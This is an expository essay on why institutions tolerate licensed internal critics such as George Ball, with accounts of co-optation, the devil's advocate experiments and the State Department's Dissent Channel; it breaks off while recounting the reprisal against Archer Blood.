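# Why licensed internal critics are tolerated but seldom change practice in technical fields

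## What a licensed internal critic is, and how to tell whether one has any effect

A licensed internal critic is an insider whose criticism an institution permits or invites. Banks employ risk officers to object to trades, and companies employ ethics advisers. Economists have used the presidential address of their own association to attack how economists work, and the companies that train the most capable AI models pay researchers to study the dangers of those models. Institutions tolerate a good deal of this criticism and often agree with it in public. Many people believe that these critics seldom change what anyone does, but that could be wrong, or true only of some fields. Testing it requires first defining who counts as a licensed critic and what counts as an effect.

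Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from a case in American foreign policy. George Ball was under secretary of state, the second-ranking official in the State Department, under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. He argued inside the Johnson administration against going to war in Vietnam but lost the argument.

### George Ball and the domestication of dissenters

James Thomson's *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968) describes how the administration dealt with people like Ball. According to the Overseas Press Club, which gave the article a prize, Thomson had been special assistant to three senior State Department officials in turn and then spent two years on the National Security Council staff. By 1968 he was teaching history at Harvard.

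Thomson's explanation was that the government neutralised its doubters by making them comfortable, which he called the "domestication of dissenters". He thought this suited both the dissenter, who wanted to stay on the inside, and his colleagues, who wanted a clear conscience. When Ball began to voice doubts, his colleagues made him the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak his piece at intervals during the escalation. Ball could feel that he had fought for the right side, the others could feel that they had given the case for withdrawal a full hearing, and the escalation went on. Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admitted that he too felt a sense of dignity and acceptance when his White House superior called him his "favorite dove".

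Thomson added a second mechanism, the "effectiveness" trap. An official relies mainly on his reputation for getting things done, and each objection weakens it. He therefore gives way on the current issue so that he can be useful on later ones. He decides against resigning for the same reason, because he would have no influence at all outside the government. Doubters also helped promote the war. One doubter, a senior colleague of Thomson's, spent three quarters of his working days on public relations for it, answering prominent critics and receiving delegations of angry Quakers and clergymen. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet entitled *Why Vietnam*, and he fought unsuccessfully to have a question mark added to the title.

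The economist Albert Hirschman took up Thomson's account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain from within, which he called voice. *Listen Closely*, Jeremy Adelman's reappraisal of the book after fifty years, retells an example of how the two interact, which Hirschman found in an eighteenth-century economist. European monarchs began to heed bankers once the bankers could move their money abroad. An official dissenter can make no such threat if everyone knows he will stay. His role also makes his objections predictable, so colleagues hear him out and discount them. And he keeps finding reasons to stay, because the worse the policy becomes, the more firmly he believes that his presence is preventing something worse.

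Scholars disagree about how much the power of voice depends on exit. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Leonard Schoppa criticises recent theorists who derive all power from the ability to leave easily. He argues that people who cannot easily leave have more reason to organise and complain together. On this view, a critic who stays can still be powerful if he can find allies.

Lyndon Johnson licensed George Ball to criticise his Vietnam policy, but apparently did not want him to recruit allies. Mark White's *George Ball's Dissent in the 1960s* (2007) dates the licence to 19 September 1964. Ball had just argued against sending another naval patrol into the Gulf of Tonkin. Johnson saw merit on both sides and asked him to act as critic of his more hawkish colleagues. By 5 October Ball had written sixty-seven pages that questioned the assumptions behind the policy and recommended a negotiated settlement.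 He gave copies to the secretary of state, the national security adviser and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, and all three rejected his recommendations. Ball recalled that McNamara treated the paper "like a poisonous snake". When Ball persuaded another senior diplomat to back a memorandum in February 1965, Johnson turned cold. White infers that Johnson thought it useful to have one devil's advocate but would not tolerate a faction.

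Johnson did not see Ball's long paper until late February, when Moyers passed it to him. He found it fascinating and called a meeting to discuss it. McNamara replied that Ball had vastly exaggerated the difficulties, and the policy did not change. In July Johnson took the country to war despite Ball's open opposition.

White's verdict on Ball is "too little, too late", which is much harsher than Thomson's. Ball warned Kennedy in November 1961 that Vietnam would draw in 300,000 men, then attended twenty-five meetings with him on the subject without speaking out like that again. In August 1963 he backed a telegram that encouraged South Vietnamese generals to overthrow their president. A year later he helped draft the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which gave Johnson broad authority to use force, and in February 1965 he raised no objection when Johnson approved the sustained bombing of North Vietnam.

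This matters for the theory as well as for Ball's reputation. Thomson says Ball had doubts first and settled into the comfortable role later. White places most of the sustained dissent after Johnson's invitation and thinks the invitation largely prompted it. If White is right, the licence drew out criticism that Ball would otherwise have kept to himself, even if it then blunted that criticism. Thomson conceded something similar when he said that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent or left early.

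### Where a licence comes from

A licence permits criticism only on certain topics and to certain audiences, and usually only in a certain tone. Ball could write to the president at length about the war, but he could not organise others against it.

Some critics get their licence from the post they hold. Risk officers, inspectors and ombudsmen are employed to find fault, and the permission stays with the post when the holder leaves. But whoever writes the job description can also narrow it or abolish the job.

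A procedure licenses anyone who follows its steps to criticise. A journal that prints comments on its own articles has such a procedure, as does a ministry with a dissent channel, a formal route for staff to send disagreement to senior decision-makers. The critic needs no special rank, but the rules determine who reads the message and whether anyone has to answer it.

A licence can also come from personal standing. Tenure, a famous discovery or long friendship with the person in charge can make someone awkward to silence. Such licences tend to cover the widest range of subjects, but they also tend to be the most fragile, because they end when the person leaves or the friendship cools. Ball's licence was mostly of this kind. He had high rank, but Johnson had personally invited his criticism, and no rule obliged Johnson to keep listening.

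The phrase "devil's advocate" suggests someone who argues a case on assignment, but Ball believed what he was saying. Disagreement from a person who holds the view is called authentic dissent. Labeling it devil's advocacy makes it sound like a role, which may make it easier to dismiss.

A licence to comment also differs from blocking power, the authority to stop or delay a decision. A safety inspector who can ground an aircraft has both, but Ball could only comment.

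The definition excludes whistleblowers and outside critics. A whistleblower discloses, without permission, what the institution wants kept quiet, typically to the press, a regulator or a legislature. Daniel Ellsberg, unlike Ball, was a whistleblower. He worked on Vietnam policy and in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war. An outside critic needs no permission because he has no position in the institution to lose. Adelman's example is Ralph Nader, whose public campaign against an unsafe Chevrolet led to the American vehicle safety act of 1966. People can move between these categories. Thomson was a domesticated dissenter in 1965 and an outside critic by 1968.

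### What criticism needs besides permission

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher of science Helen Longino set out four conditions a scientific community must meet for criticism to improve its beliefs. She refined them in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002).

1. Venues: the community has recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
2. Uptake: members respond to criticism with new data, reasons and arguments, and revise their beliefs where the criticism is sound.
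3. Shared standards: critic and criticised accept some common public standards for judging a claim.
4. Tempered equality of authority: a person's views carry weight according to ability and training, and power or position does not settle the argument.

A licence supplies the first of these, a venue. Ball had memoranda and meetings with the president, but the other three depended on his colleagues.

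Uptake is the hardest condition to judge because it does not require agreement. A community that examines a criticism and rejects it for good reasons has met the condition. McNamara did answer Ball. Ball recalled that his attempt to force a systematic re-examination had failed, but it is difficult to tell from his recollection whether McNamara engaged with the evidence or merely outtalked him.

The policy's architects lacked shared standards. Thomson reported that they remained confused about whether they were fighting a civil war or an invasion, so they had no agreed measure of success. Many treated the war as a test of national will, and by that standard doubting it showed only a lack of will. Ball was instead asking whether bombing and troops would produce a stable government in Saigon. As for authority, Thomson observed that the more sensitive an issue became, the more completely senior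 generalists shut out the specialists, who were mostly pessimists.

In Longino's scheme, a community's goals are supposed to be open to criticism, yet a criticism earns a response only if it is relevant to those goals. An insider who doubts the goal itself can therefore find his objection ruled irrelevant. Two days after Kennedy's assassination, Johnson told his advisers, including Ball, that he would not lose in Vietnam. Ball thought nation-building in the Third World was an illusion and wanted Washington to concentrate on Europe. Much of his criticism was relevant only to people willing to reconsider the goal.

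Longino's idea of uptake applies to governments as well as to science, even though a scientific question can stay open for decades and a government may have to act within days. A deadline only limits how long uptake can take. White recounts that Ball returned to the question, arguing to Johnson in April 1965 that the bombing was not working and pressing for a settlement again that summer, but the escalation went on.

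### Four steps of effect

The question "Did they listen?" is too vague to settle arguments about influence. A four-step scale separates things that people often treat as the same.

| Step | What an observer would need to see | What can pass for it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | Decision-makers take up the criticism and answer it | Courtesy, or praise for the critic's candour |
| Written into policy | A rule, guideline, budget or official position changes | New wording with no one responsible for carrying it out |
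| Practised | People routinely do the work differently | Compliance during inspections, or in one showcase unit |
| Outcome improved | The harm that the critic warned of becomes rarer or smaller | An improvement with some other cause |

Long-lasting gaps between an organisation's formal policy and its daily work are common enough that sociologists have a name for them, decoupling. Thomson gave a small example from April 1965. After years in which much of official Washington had treated negotiation as unacceptable, Johnson offered "unconditional discussions" in a speech. The secretary of state then told reporters privately that nothing had changed, since discussions were not negotiations. Someone who read only the speech would have concluded that the administration's doves had succeeded.

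By July 1965 Ball had reached only the first step. In *Compromise Solution for South Vietnam*, Ball (1965) warned Johnson that no one could assure him of victory, however many hundred thousand troops he sent. Johnson had read Ball's arguments, questioned him and said he was interested, but he sent the troops anyway.

Ball seems to have had more influence over a longer period. The American Conservative, a magazine sympathetic to him, reports that Moyers, the former secretary of state Dean Acheson and Clark Clifford all credited his memoranda with turning them against the war. Clifford became secretary of defence in 1968 and pressed Johnson to wind the war down. Ball's biographer James Bill concluded that Ball did not change the policy but did force the president's circle to think through its assumptions. These sources are friendly to Ball, and people who change their minds late have some reason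 to credit a respectable influence. Still, their accounts suggest that a critic can lose one decision and affect a later one through people he persuaded. The delay made changing course harder. Ball (1971), in *Under Secretary George Ball*, told an interviewer that a change was always possible but became harder with each new commitment of men.

The scale records how far a change went. Showing that the critic caused it also requires evidence that, without the critic, the change would have come later or not at all. Successful changes do not always follow the steps in order. Engineers may adopt a colleague's suggestion right away but add it to the manual a year later, or never.

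### Why nobody knows the success rate

In principle, the success rate of licensed critics is the number of their criticisms that changed practice divided by the total number they made. Both numbers are hard to get.

Successful criticism tends to be forgotten because, once a team adopts an objection, it becomes a design change or a line in a checklist, and newcomers take it for the ordinary way of working. No one writes a history of a disaster that was avoided. Rejected criticism is remembered better, but only when events prove the critic right. A modern editor's introduction to Ball's memorandum of July 1965 calls his warning "prophetic", and more than half a century later The American Conservative's *Where Is Joe Biden's 'Devil's Advocate'?* held him up as the kind of adviser a president needs. Officials who warned just as earnestly against policies that turned out well don't receive this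 kind of praise.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose licensed critics in some field make 100 criticisms, of which 60 are sound and 40 mistaken. The field acts on 30 of the sound ones and rejects the rest, so the critics' true success rate is 30 per cent, or 50 per cent if only sound criticisms are counted. Suppose also that people later remember 2 of the 30 adopted criticisms, 20 of the 30 sound ones that were rejected, and none of the mistaken ones. Anyone who relies on the remembered cases will find 2 successes in 22, about 9 per cent, and conclude that institutions hardly ever act on criticism.

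It is also possible to overstate a critic's effect. Organisations like to advertise that they welcome criticism, and may report an acknowledgement as though it were a change in practice. Adelman complains that big organisations often make a show of listening and then do nothing. Other effects go unrecorded, since a manager who expects the risk officer to challenge a bad proposal may never bring it to the meeting.

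The best remedy is a list compiled before the outcomes were known, such as a register of dissent messages, a file of audit findings or the published comments on a journal's articles. A researcher can follow every item on it, including the dull and mistaken ones, and see which step each reached. Even a good register omits objections that critics kept to themselves, as Ball did in all those meetings with Kennedy.

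## What institutions gain by tolerating critics

Internal critics take up time, annoy their colleagues and sometimes embarrass their employer. Institutions that put up with them usually get something in return, even if nobody acts on the objections. The main gains are legitimacy, the absorption of opponents, staff loyalty and information, and only the last requires anyone to consider whether the critic is right.

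### Legitimacy

The standard account of how appearances help an organisation is *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). They argued that organisations have so many departments, programmes and procedures with little bearing on their daily work because investors, courts, regulators and the public expect a proper organisation to have them. A firm with a safety department looks more responsible than one without, whatever their accident rates. Meeting these expectations brings in money and support, which help the organisation survive even if the department does not make it more efficient.

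In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, once economics had become a respected profession, companies found it useful to commission econometric analyses, which reassured investors and customers even if no one read or believed them. After a failure, managers could also use the analyses to show that they had followed a prudent procedure. Meyer and Rowan did not write about internal critics, but a critic can serve both purposes. In good times, managers can point to him as evidence that they are open to challenge, and after a disaster they can say that they heard the objections before they decided.

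These formal arrangements often get in the way of the work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and different outside groups demand incompatible things. An organisation that inspected itself closely would only produce a record of its own inconsistencies. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations cope by decoupling, which means letting daily work diverge from the formal structure. Managers delegate the work to professionals without examining it closely. They also state goals vaguely and avoid collecting figures on results; hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates. Inspections still happen, but they are mostly ceremonial, and everyone assumes in good faith that everyone else is doing their job.

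Decoupling lets an organisation adopt a critic's language while its work stays the same. Suppose a pharmacist complains that her hospital's wards record drug doses carelessly. The director agrees, announces a "culture of medication safety" and appoints the pharmacist to chair a new committee. But the committee never sees the wards' error records, and the nurses get no more time per patient. The pharmacist's phrases now appear in the annual report, but the wards make as many mistakes as before. Technology companies have been accused of treating their ethics staff in a similar way.

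The theory also suggests that critics are most likely to be decorative where results are hard to measure, because organisations there depend more on looking legitimate. Meyer and Rowan placed organisations on a continuum, from producers whose customers can easily judge the product to schools, government bureaucracies and research units, whose output is hard to appraise. Much criticism in technical fields concerns research methods or remote risks, where results are very hard to measure.

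However, the article is a theory illustrated with examples. Meyer and Rowan ended with a list of studies for others to run, such as one on whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections. They also argued that the confidence produced by ceremony was not fraudulent, because people who commit themselves to the official picture often work hard behind the scenes to make things run. The fact that a critic has a grand title and little influence is therefore weak evidence that anyone set out to deceive.

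### Co-optation

When critics have enough support to threaten an organisation, it may protect itself by bringing them in. The sociologist Philip Selznick described this in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), his study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region. He defined co-optation as absorbing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert a threat to its stability or existence. In formal co-optation, the newcomers get visible posts and share responsibility for decisions, but not the power to make them. In informal co-optation, the organisation quietly gives real power to a group strong enough to harm it.

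The TVA's farm policy was Selznick's main example of informal co-optation. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA)*, two of the agency's three directors, David Lilienthal and Harcourt Morgan, decided that all its agricultural programmes should cooperate with the region's land-grant colleges, the public universities that trained and advised farmers. Harcourt Morgan was to control the programmes. Lilienthal cared most about public electricity and thought it wise to accommodate local interests. The chairman, Arthur Morgan, had more utopian plans for the valley, but the other two allied against him and frustrated him for five years.

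In Selznick's account, the colleges and their allies in the farm lobby then changed the TVA. They disliked public ownership of land, and the agency gave up its early policy of buying a wide protective strip around its reservoirs. Its agricultural staff also resisted the work of rival New Deal agencies in the valley. This changed practice as well as policy, though conservationists thought the change was for the worse.

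Selznick's case shows that a co-opted critic can influence the institution, although people who call a critic "co-opted" usually mean that he has been neutralised. Selznick's distinction suggests when a critic gains this influence. The colleges had their own staff across the region and political allies whom the TVA needed. George Ball had high office, but his licence to criticise the Vietnam policy depended on Lyndon Johnson's goodwill, which cooled when Ball found an ally. A critic is more likely to get a share of the decisions, rather than only a title, if he has an independent base and not just a good name.

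It is less clear that co-optation caused the change at the TVA. Harcourt Morgan had been president of the University of Tennessee, a land-grant college, and had a vote on the board from the start. SUNY Press' *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the agency's early years, emphasizes New Deal conflicts, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". On that reading, the change happened because one faction won. The colleges were also an outside interest, not licensed critics in the strict sense, so the case is better evidence of how absorption works than of what most internal critics can expect.

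### Loyalty and retention

Hirschman's argument about exit and voice implies that people who can complain have less reason to leave. Tolerating critics can therefore help an employer whose specialists are expensive to replace. The benefit is greater if a specialist who resigns can explain why in public, since critics who stay usually keep their criticism inside the institution. Thomson's domesticated dissenter is the extreme case, a man who stayed in his post partly because he was allowed to object.

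There is some evidence that letting employees complain helps to retain them. Daniel Spencer's *Employee Voice and Employee Retention* (1986) compared 111 American hospitals and found that those with more procedures for voicing dissatisfaction kept more of their employees, whether or not they had a union. This is a correlation, and well-run hospitals may have both more procedures and happier staff. Employees in the hospitals with more procedures also had higher expectations that problems would be solved, which suggests that a procedure that never solves anything may stop helping to retain staff. Most complaints these procedures handle are ordinary grievances about work, and a scientist who thinks his employer's whole method is wrong may be harder to satisfy.

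### Information

The benign explanation is that managers tolerate critics because they want to find out what is wrong. Managers who want this may still reject most objections, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that they aren't listening. Suppose a company's critics raise 20 objections a year, and each costs €1,000 to investigate. Sixteen are mistaken, and the other four each save the company €50,000. The company rejects 80 per cent of the objections, but it saves €200,000 after spending €20,000 on investigations.

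Managers can also have good reason to reject an objection that is correct. The remedy may be worse than the harm, or they may already be dealing with the problem in a different way. Critics sometimes contradict each other. A specialist may be right about his own part of a system without seeing what a change would do to the rest.

This explanation predicts that good objections will fare better than bad ones. *Shooting the messenger*, an experimental study of responses to criticism of a group, offers some support. The quality of an argument affected how people responded to critics from their own group, but not to critics from outside. The study concerned groups in general, and it does not show that managers weigh objections well when money or their own reputation is at stake. Still, it gives an institution that wants information a reason to keep some critics inside, where people are more likely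 to consider what they say.

### Why insiders get more latitude than outsiders

People prefer inside critics even when insiders and outsiders use the same words. Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) tested this preference in three experiments, reported in *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*. In the first, Australians read a script in which someone made either negative or positive comments about Australia. The researchers told some readers that the speaker was Australian and others that the speaker was foreign. Readers tolerated criticism from an Australian surprisingly well but reacted defensively to a foreigner. The second experiment found the same pattern when the group was university students. In the third, the researchers looked for the reason and found that people saw insiders' criticism as more legitimate and more constructive.

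People react less defensively to criticism of their group from insiders than from outsiders, which psychologists call the intergroup sensitivity effect. The critic's motive seems to matter more than their knowledge of the group. In the University of Queensland's *It's ok if we say it, no one else can* (2004), Matthew Hornsey said that foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met just as much defensiveness as foreigners who had never been there. *A Further Examination of the Intergroup Sensitivity Effect* (Tan, 2016) describes experiments from *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) in which people credited insiders with more constructive motives, which helped to explain their less defensive reactions.

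An insider can lose this advantage. Tan reports that it disappears when the critic is new to the group or seems weakly attached to it, and that insiders get a worse reception if they speak in public or during a conflict with another group. *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) found that people thought it less appropriate for a member to criticise the group in front of outsiders. *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism* (Adelman and Dasgupta, 2018) found in three experiments that the advantage vanished when people felt their group was under threat. This is a problem for anyone who relies on internal critics, because an organisation may most need to hear what is wrong with it when it is under attack.

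Seniority matters as well as membership. In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, Hollander (1958) proposed that each member of a group has a store of goodwill, which he called idiosyncrasy credit, measured by how far the member can depart from the group's expectations before being punished. Members earn credit by conforming early on and by being good at the group's work. Being well liked or having status elsewhere also helps. Members lose credit by deviating or performing badly, and the group no longer regards someone with no credit left as a member. Hollander added that a high-status member loses less credit than a marginal one for the same deviation.

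This explains why a field may listen politely to an attack on its methods from a celebrated professor, who has spent decades doing what the field expects, and resent the same attack from a doctoral student. It also explains how Thomson's "effectiveness" trap works, in which each objection an official made weakened their standing to make the next one.

Hollander's article was theoretical, but later experiments fit part of it. In the two studies reported in *Responses to within‐group criticism*, Tarrant and Campbell had people read criticism from group members who had either kept to a group norm or broken it. People judged the critics who had broken the norm more harshly in both studies. People also feel free to deviate for reasons other than credit. Phillips (2001) cites older studies in which conformity was highest in the middle of a hierarchy, while people at the top felt secure enough to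 deviate and people at the bottom felt free to defy convention. Hollander's theory is about how much deviation a group will tolerate, so it helps to explain why licensed critics tend to come from the top.

Hollander also warned that having plenty of credit does not guarantee influence. A person may never use it, and a high position brings new expectations that are harder for its holder to break. A group may expect a respected senior member to complain, in which case his complaints change nothing.

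### Did liking the critic change anyone's behaviour?

The experiments mostly cannot show whether people act on criticism. Participants typically rated the critic's personality, how far they agreed, whether the comments were constructive and how negative they felt. Agreement is the closest of these measures to acting on the criticism, but participants did not have to change anything. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, complain that the classic studies were mostly too small and relied on answers that had no consequences.

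Thürmer and McCrea measured behaviour in five experiments with 787 participants in total. They found that people would pay more to punish an outside critic than an insider who had made the same criticism. Two larger studies, with 1,459 and 828 participants, confirmed the effect. This is good evidence that people treat inside critics better, but it does not show that people do what those critics recommend.

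Internal critics may be treated better because of a general convention about who can criticise whom, rather than because people are defending their own group. Sutton, Elder and Douglas (2006) found in *Reactions to internal and external criticism of outgroups* that bystanders with no stake in the matter also preferred internal critics, which suggests such a convention. It can protect critics without helping their arguments.

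A few studies bear more directly on reform. Brander and Hornsey (2006), in *Intergroup sensitivity effect and the war in Iraq*, describe their result as attitudes and intentions diverging. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2021), in *Don't tell me about my moral failures but motivate me to improve*, argue that criticism from outside works better when it targets people's competence rather than their morals. *Who says we are bad people* (2010), on environmental behaviour, concluded that people can be surprisingly responsive to outside criticism if doing nothing might make them look bad to others. An institution may therefore like its internal critics more than outside ones and still act faster when a newspaper criticises it.

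### Telling appearance from information

Whether an institution keeps a critic for show or to learn from him, it may praise him in public and reject most of his objections. The two kinds of institution should differ in what they give the critic to work with and in what they do with his criticism. The table lists the expected differences. It extends Meyer and Rowan's argument that organisations concerned with appearances avoid inspection and hide data on performance.

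| What to check | Tolerance for appearance | Tolerance for information |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The critic works from public or summary figures | The critic sees the raw results, including embarrassing ones |
| Staff and time | The role is a title added to a full-time job | The critic has analysts and enough time to check claims |
| Timing | The hearing comes after the decision | The hearing comes while managers can still change the plan |
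| Replies | The critic gets thanks, or silence | Someone gives written reasons, and the critic can answer them |
| Audience | Outsiders hear about the critic more than colleagues do | The people who do the work read the criticism |

No single row is conclusive. A company may have legitimate privacy or security reasons for withholding data. Written replies can become a formality, with a junior official pasting the same paragraph under every objection. Motives are also often mixed, since a manager who really wants criticism has good reason to advertise that.

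A stronger test would look at which objections succeed. Independent experts could grade a register of criticisms without knowing the outcomes, and a researcher could then compare the grades with the outcomes. If managers want information, they should act on sound objections much more often than on poor ones, and some of the sound objections they act on should be expensive to fix. If they want to appear open to criticism, cost and publicity should predict their response better than quality does. They would then accept objections that need only new wording and reject those that require changes to the work itself.

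Johnson considered Ball's long memorandum while he could still have changed course, but only after it had been with Ball's colleagues for more than four months.

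## Appointed dissenters and official dissent channels

An organisation that wants to hear objections can appoint someone to argue against each plan, or open a formal channel for any employee to send objections to the top, instead of waiting for someone like George Ball to volunteer them. Both arrangements depend less on one leader's goodwill than Ball's licence did. But experiments suggest that appointing a critic weakens the criticism, and a channel that guarantees a reply may still change no decisions.

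### Does it matter whether the critic means it?

The Catholic Church introduced the devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and business schools later taught the technique to executives. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, thought the technique was a poor substitute for someone who really disagreed. In 1998 she began testing it with three graduate students, and she describes two of the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

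In the first experiment, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing among eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000. Nemeth had picked a case in which everyone favoured a low award, under $150,000. Each participant saw preprogrammed messages in place of the other three members' own. Two of the three agreed with the participant. The third also agreed in some groups, but in others argued for a high award, either as his own opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. He made the same arguments whether or not he had been asked to dissent.

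Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a genuine opponent listed the most thoughts of their own, not counting paraphrases of the case or of other people's comments, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether the devil's advocate failed because nobody knew what he really thought. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice typed the same scripted objections to every group. In one condition she was simply a dissenter. In the other three, the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate, and the rest of the group either did not know her real opinion, knew that she privately agreed with them, or knew that she believed what she was arguing.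 Afterwards each participant wrote down as many solutions as possible. Only the plain dissenter led people to produce more solutions, and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did equally badly on every measure. Nemeth's account ranks the conditions but does not give the size of the differences, so it is hard to tell how much an organisation loses by appointing its critics.

The plain dissenter was also acting, since she typed from a script. She differed from the devil's advocate who believed her own case only because the experimenter had asked the advocate to object. Ball's position in 1964 was much like that advocate's, since he meant what he argued but Johnson had asked him to argue it. The invitation made his objections predictable and, if the laboratory result holds for governments, also made them less effective.

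Nemeth argues that people treat a role-player differently because they can't hope to change his mind, and because he shows no courage by speaking. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, adds that an appointed advocate has little to gain by pressing the case and often doesn't press it very hard. Every critic in Nemeth's experiment typed the same scripted words, which ruled out differences in effort, so the gap between appointed and genuine critics could be wider outside the laboratory than the one she found.

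Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested whether real disagreement or a devil's advocate better counters people's tendency to look for information that supports what they already favour. They formed groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or were split, and gave some of the groups a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more to counter the tendency, and members' confidence partly explained the difference.

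Research on business strategy is more favorable to appointed critics. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, began from earlier findings that groups make better strategic decisions with a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose a rival position, than by seeking consensus. They found a possible reason in their own data. Groups that used either technique produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their members averaged individually, and consensus groups did not.

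These findings conflict less than they seem to. Schweiger and Sandberg compared groups that had structured disagreement with groups that sought consensus, and judged the quality of the group's analysis. Nemeth mainly compared appointed critics with genuine ones, and counted the ideas individuals came up with afterwards. An appointed critic may well make a group check the assumptions behind its plan, which people can do without seriously doubting the plan. Getting more ideas out of them seems to take real disagreement. Some conflict remains, since Nemeth found that no version of the devil's advocate improved the number or quality of solutions, and a believer in the technique would have expected some improvement.

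None of these results shows that anyone changed their mind. A juror who lists good arguments on both sides may still vote for the low award. The Church abolished the traditional post of devil's advocate in 1983, but when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens to argue against her. Hitchens had called her a fraud, so his dissent was clearly sincere. The Church heard him out and decided that his argument was irrelevant, though Nemeth suspects that he still improved the scrutiny of the evidence.

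She allows that people can get close to authentic dissent by working at it. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she praises investors who, after choosing a stock, spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and then have to answer questions about it. This takes far more work than playing devil's advocate for ten minutes in a meeting. But her example comes from practice, and the experiments did not test it.

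### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's dissent channel is for people who believe the objections they raise. It grew out of the Vietnam years. In February 1971 the department told its officers that they could submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty". The new rule did not specify who could dissent, who would read the statement or what would happen to it (The Foreign Service Journal, 2023).

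In 1967, Secretary of State Dean Rusk created an office called the Open Forum to bring alternative ideas to senior officials. Its chairperson objected that nothing obliged the State Department to act on a dissent, and the Forum asked for an office that would circulate each one and respond to its recommendations. According to The Foreign Service Journal, the department formally created the Dissent Channel on 8 April 1972 and made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for acting on the messages. Internal critics therefore seem to have helped bring about the channel's best feature, the duty to reply.

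The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* also recalls a less flattering account of the channel's purpose from the New York Times, which suggested in November 1971 that the department wanted to curb leaks to the press. The two purposes are compatible, because an official who expects a serious answer from the secretary of state has less reason to telephone a reporter.

The Congressional Research Service, in *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), describes the procedure as it then stood:

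1. Any American citizen employed by the State Department or by USAID, the foreign aid agency, may send a message on a substantive question of policy.
2. The Policy Planning Staff acknowledges it within two working days. It normally passes the message to the secretary of state, the deputy secretary, the under secretary for political affairs and the chair of the Open Forum. The author can ask for a wider or narrower circulation.
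3. The Policy Planning Staff sends the author a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days, once the Open Forum has cleared it.

The citizenship rule excludes many people who know the countries concerned. In 2017 the department had about 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service staff and 50,400 locally employed staff, many of them foreign nationals. The time limit also favors the department, since a policy can be well under way after sixty working days, or about three months. The dissenter has a right to an answer, but neither the message nor the reply suspends the policy. Of the four steps of effect, the channel guarantees only that officials will acknowledge a criticism.

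Few people use the State Department's Dissent Channel. The Foreign Service Journal reports an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. A 2011 article in the same journal put the 1977 figure at 30 and the lowest at two, in 2000. It also reported that about 50 of the first 200 messages dealt with general topics such as housing allowances. The department later restricted the channel to foreign policy. Nine messages a year from some 25,000 people could mean that most diplomats can raise their disagreements in the ordinary way, or that they think the channel is useless or dangerous.

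The Congressional Research Service concluded that the messages that have become public "may rarely impact foreign policy". Diplomats used the channel to oppose the Iraq war in 2003 and 2004, and three of them also resigned. Fifty-one diplomats asked for a different policy on Syria's civil war in 2016, and in 2017 nearly 1,000 reportedly signed a message against President Trump's ban on travellers from seven Muslim-majority countries. None of these messages appears to have changed policy. The one apparent success is a 1992 message about Bosnia, which is given some credit for the 1995 Dayton peace accords. But the accords came three years later, and the message leaked, so the publicity may have had more effect than the channel.

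This sample is skewed, for the reasons that make success rates hard to establish anywhere. The department does not publish messages, so the best-known recent ones were leaked, and diplomats are most likely to leak when the dispute is large and the president has already committed himself. In many messages, diplomats make smaller requests, such as carrying out an existing policy more firmly or more gently, or reconsidering a decision before it becomes final. These requests are easier to grant and seldom make the news.

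A Foreign Service Journal article says that messages sent through the State Department's Dissent Channel do have an impact, and that officials have adapted policies, shifted timetables and developed new policies in response. The journal notes that Holly Holzer, who co-wrote the article, had run the channel as deputy director of the Policy Planning Staff, so she knew it unusually well and had some reason to think well of it. Outsiders can't check the claim because the recent messages are still classified. They can read many of the older messages, which the department declassified in 2018 together with its replies, and which form a close to ideal record of dissent.

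### Reprisals, and the channel in 2026

The best-known reprisal, against Archer Blood, came before the channel had its name. In April 1971 Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, backed a telegram from his staff protesting American policy during what they called "selective genocide" in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. President Nixon was friendly with Pakistan's president and needed Pakistan for his China policy. His administration did not change the policy and pressed the secretary of state to recall Blood to Washington.

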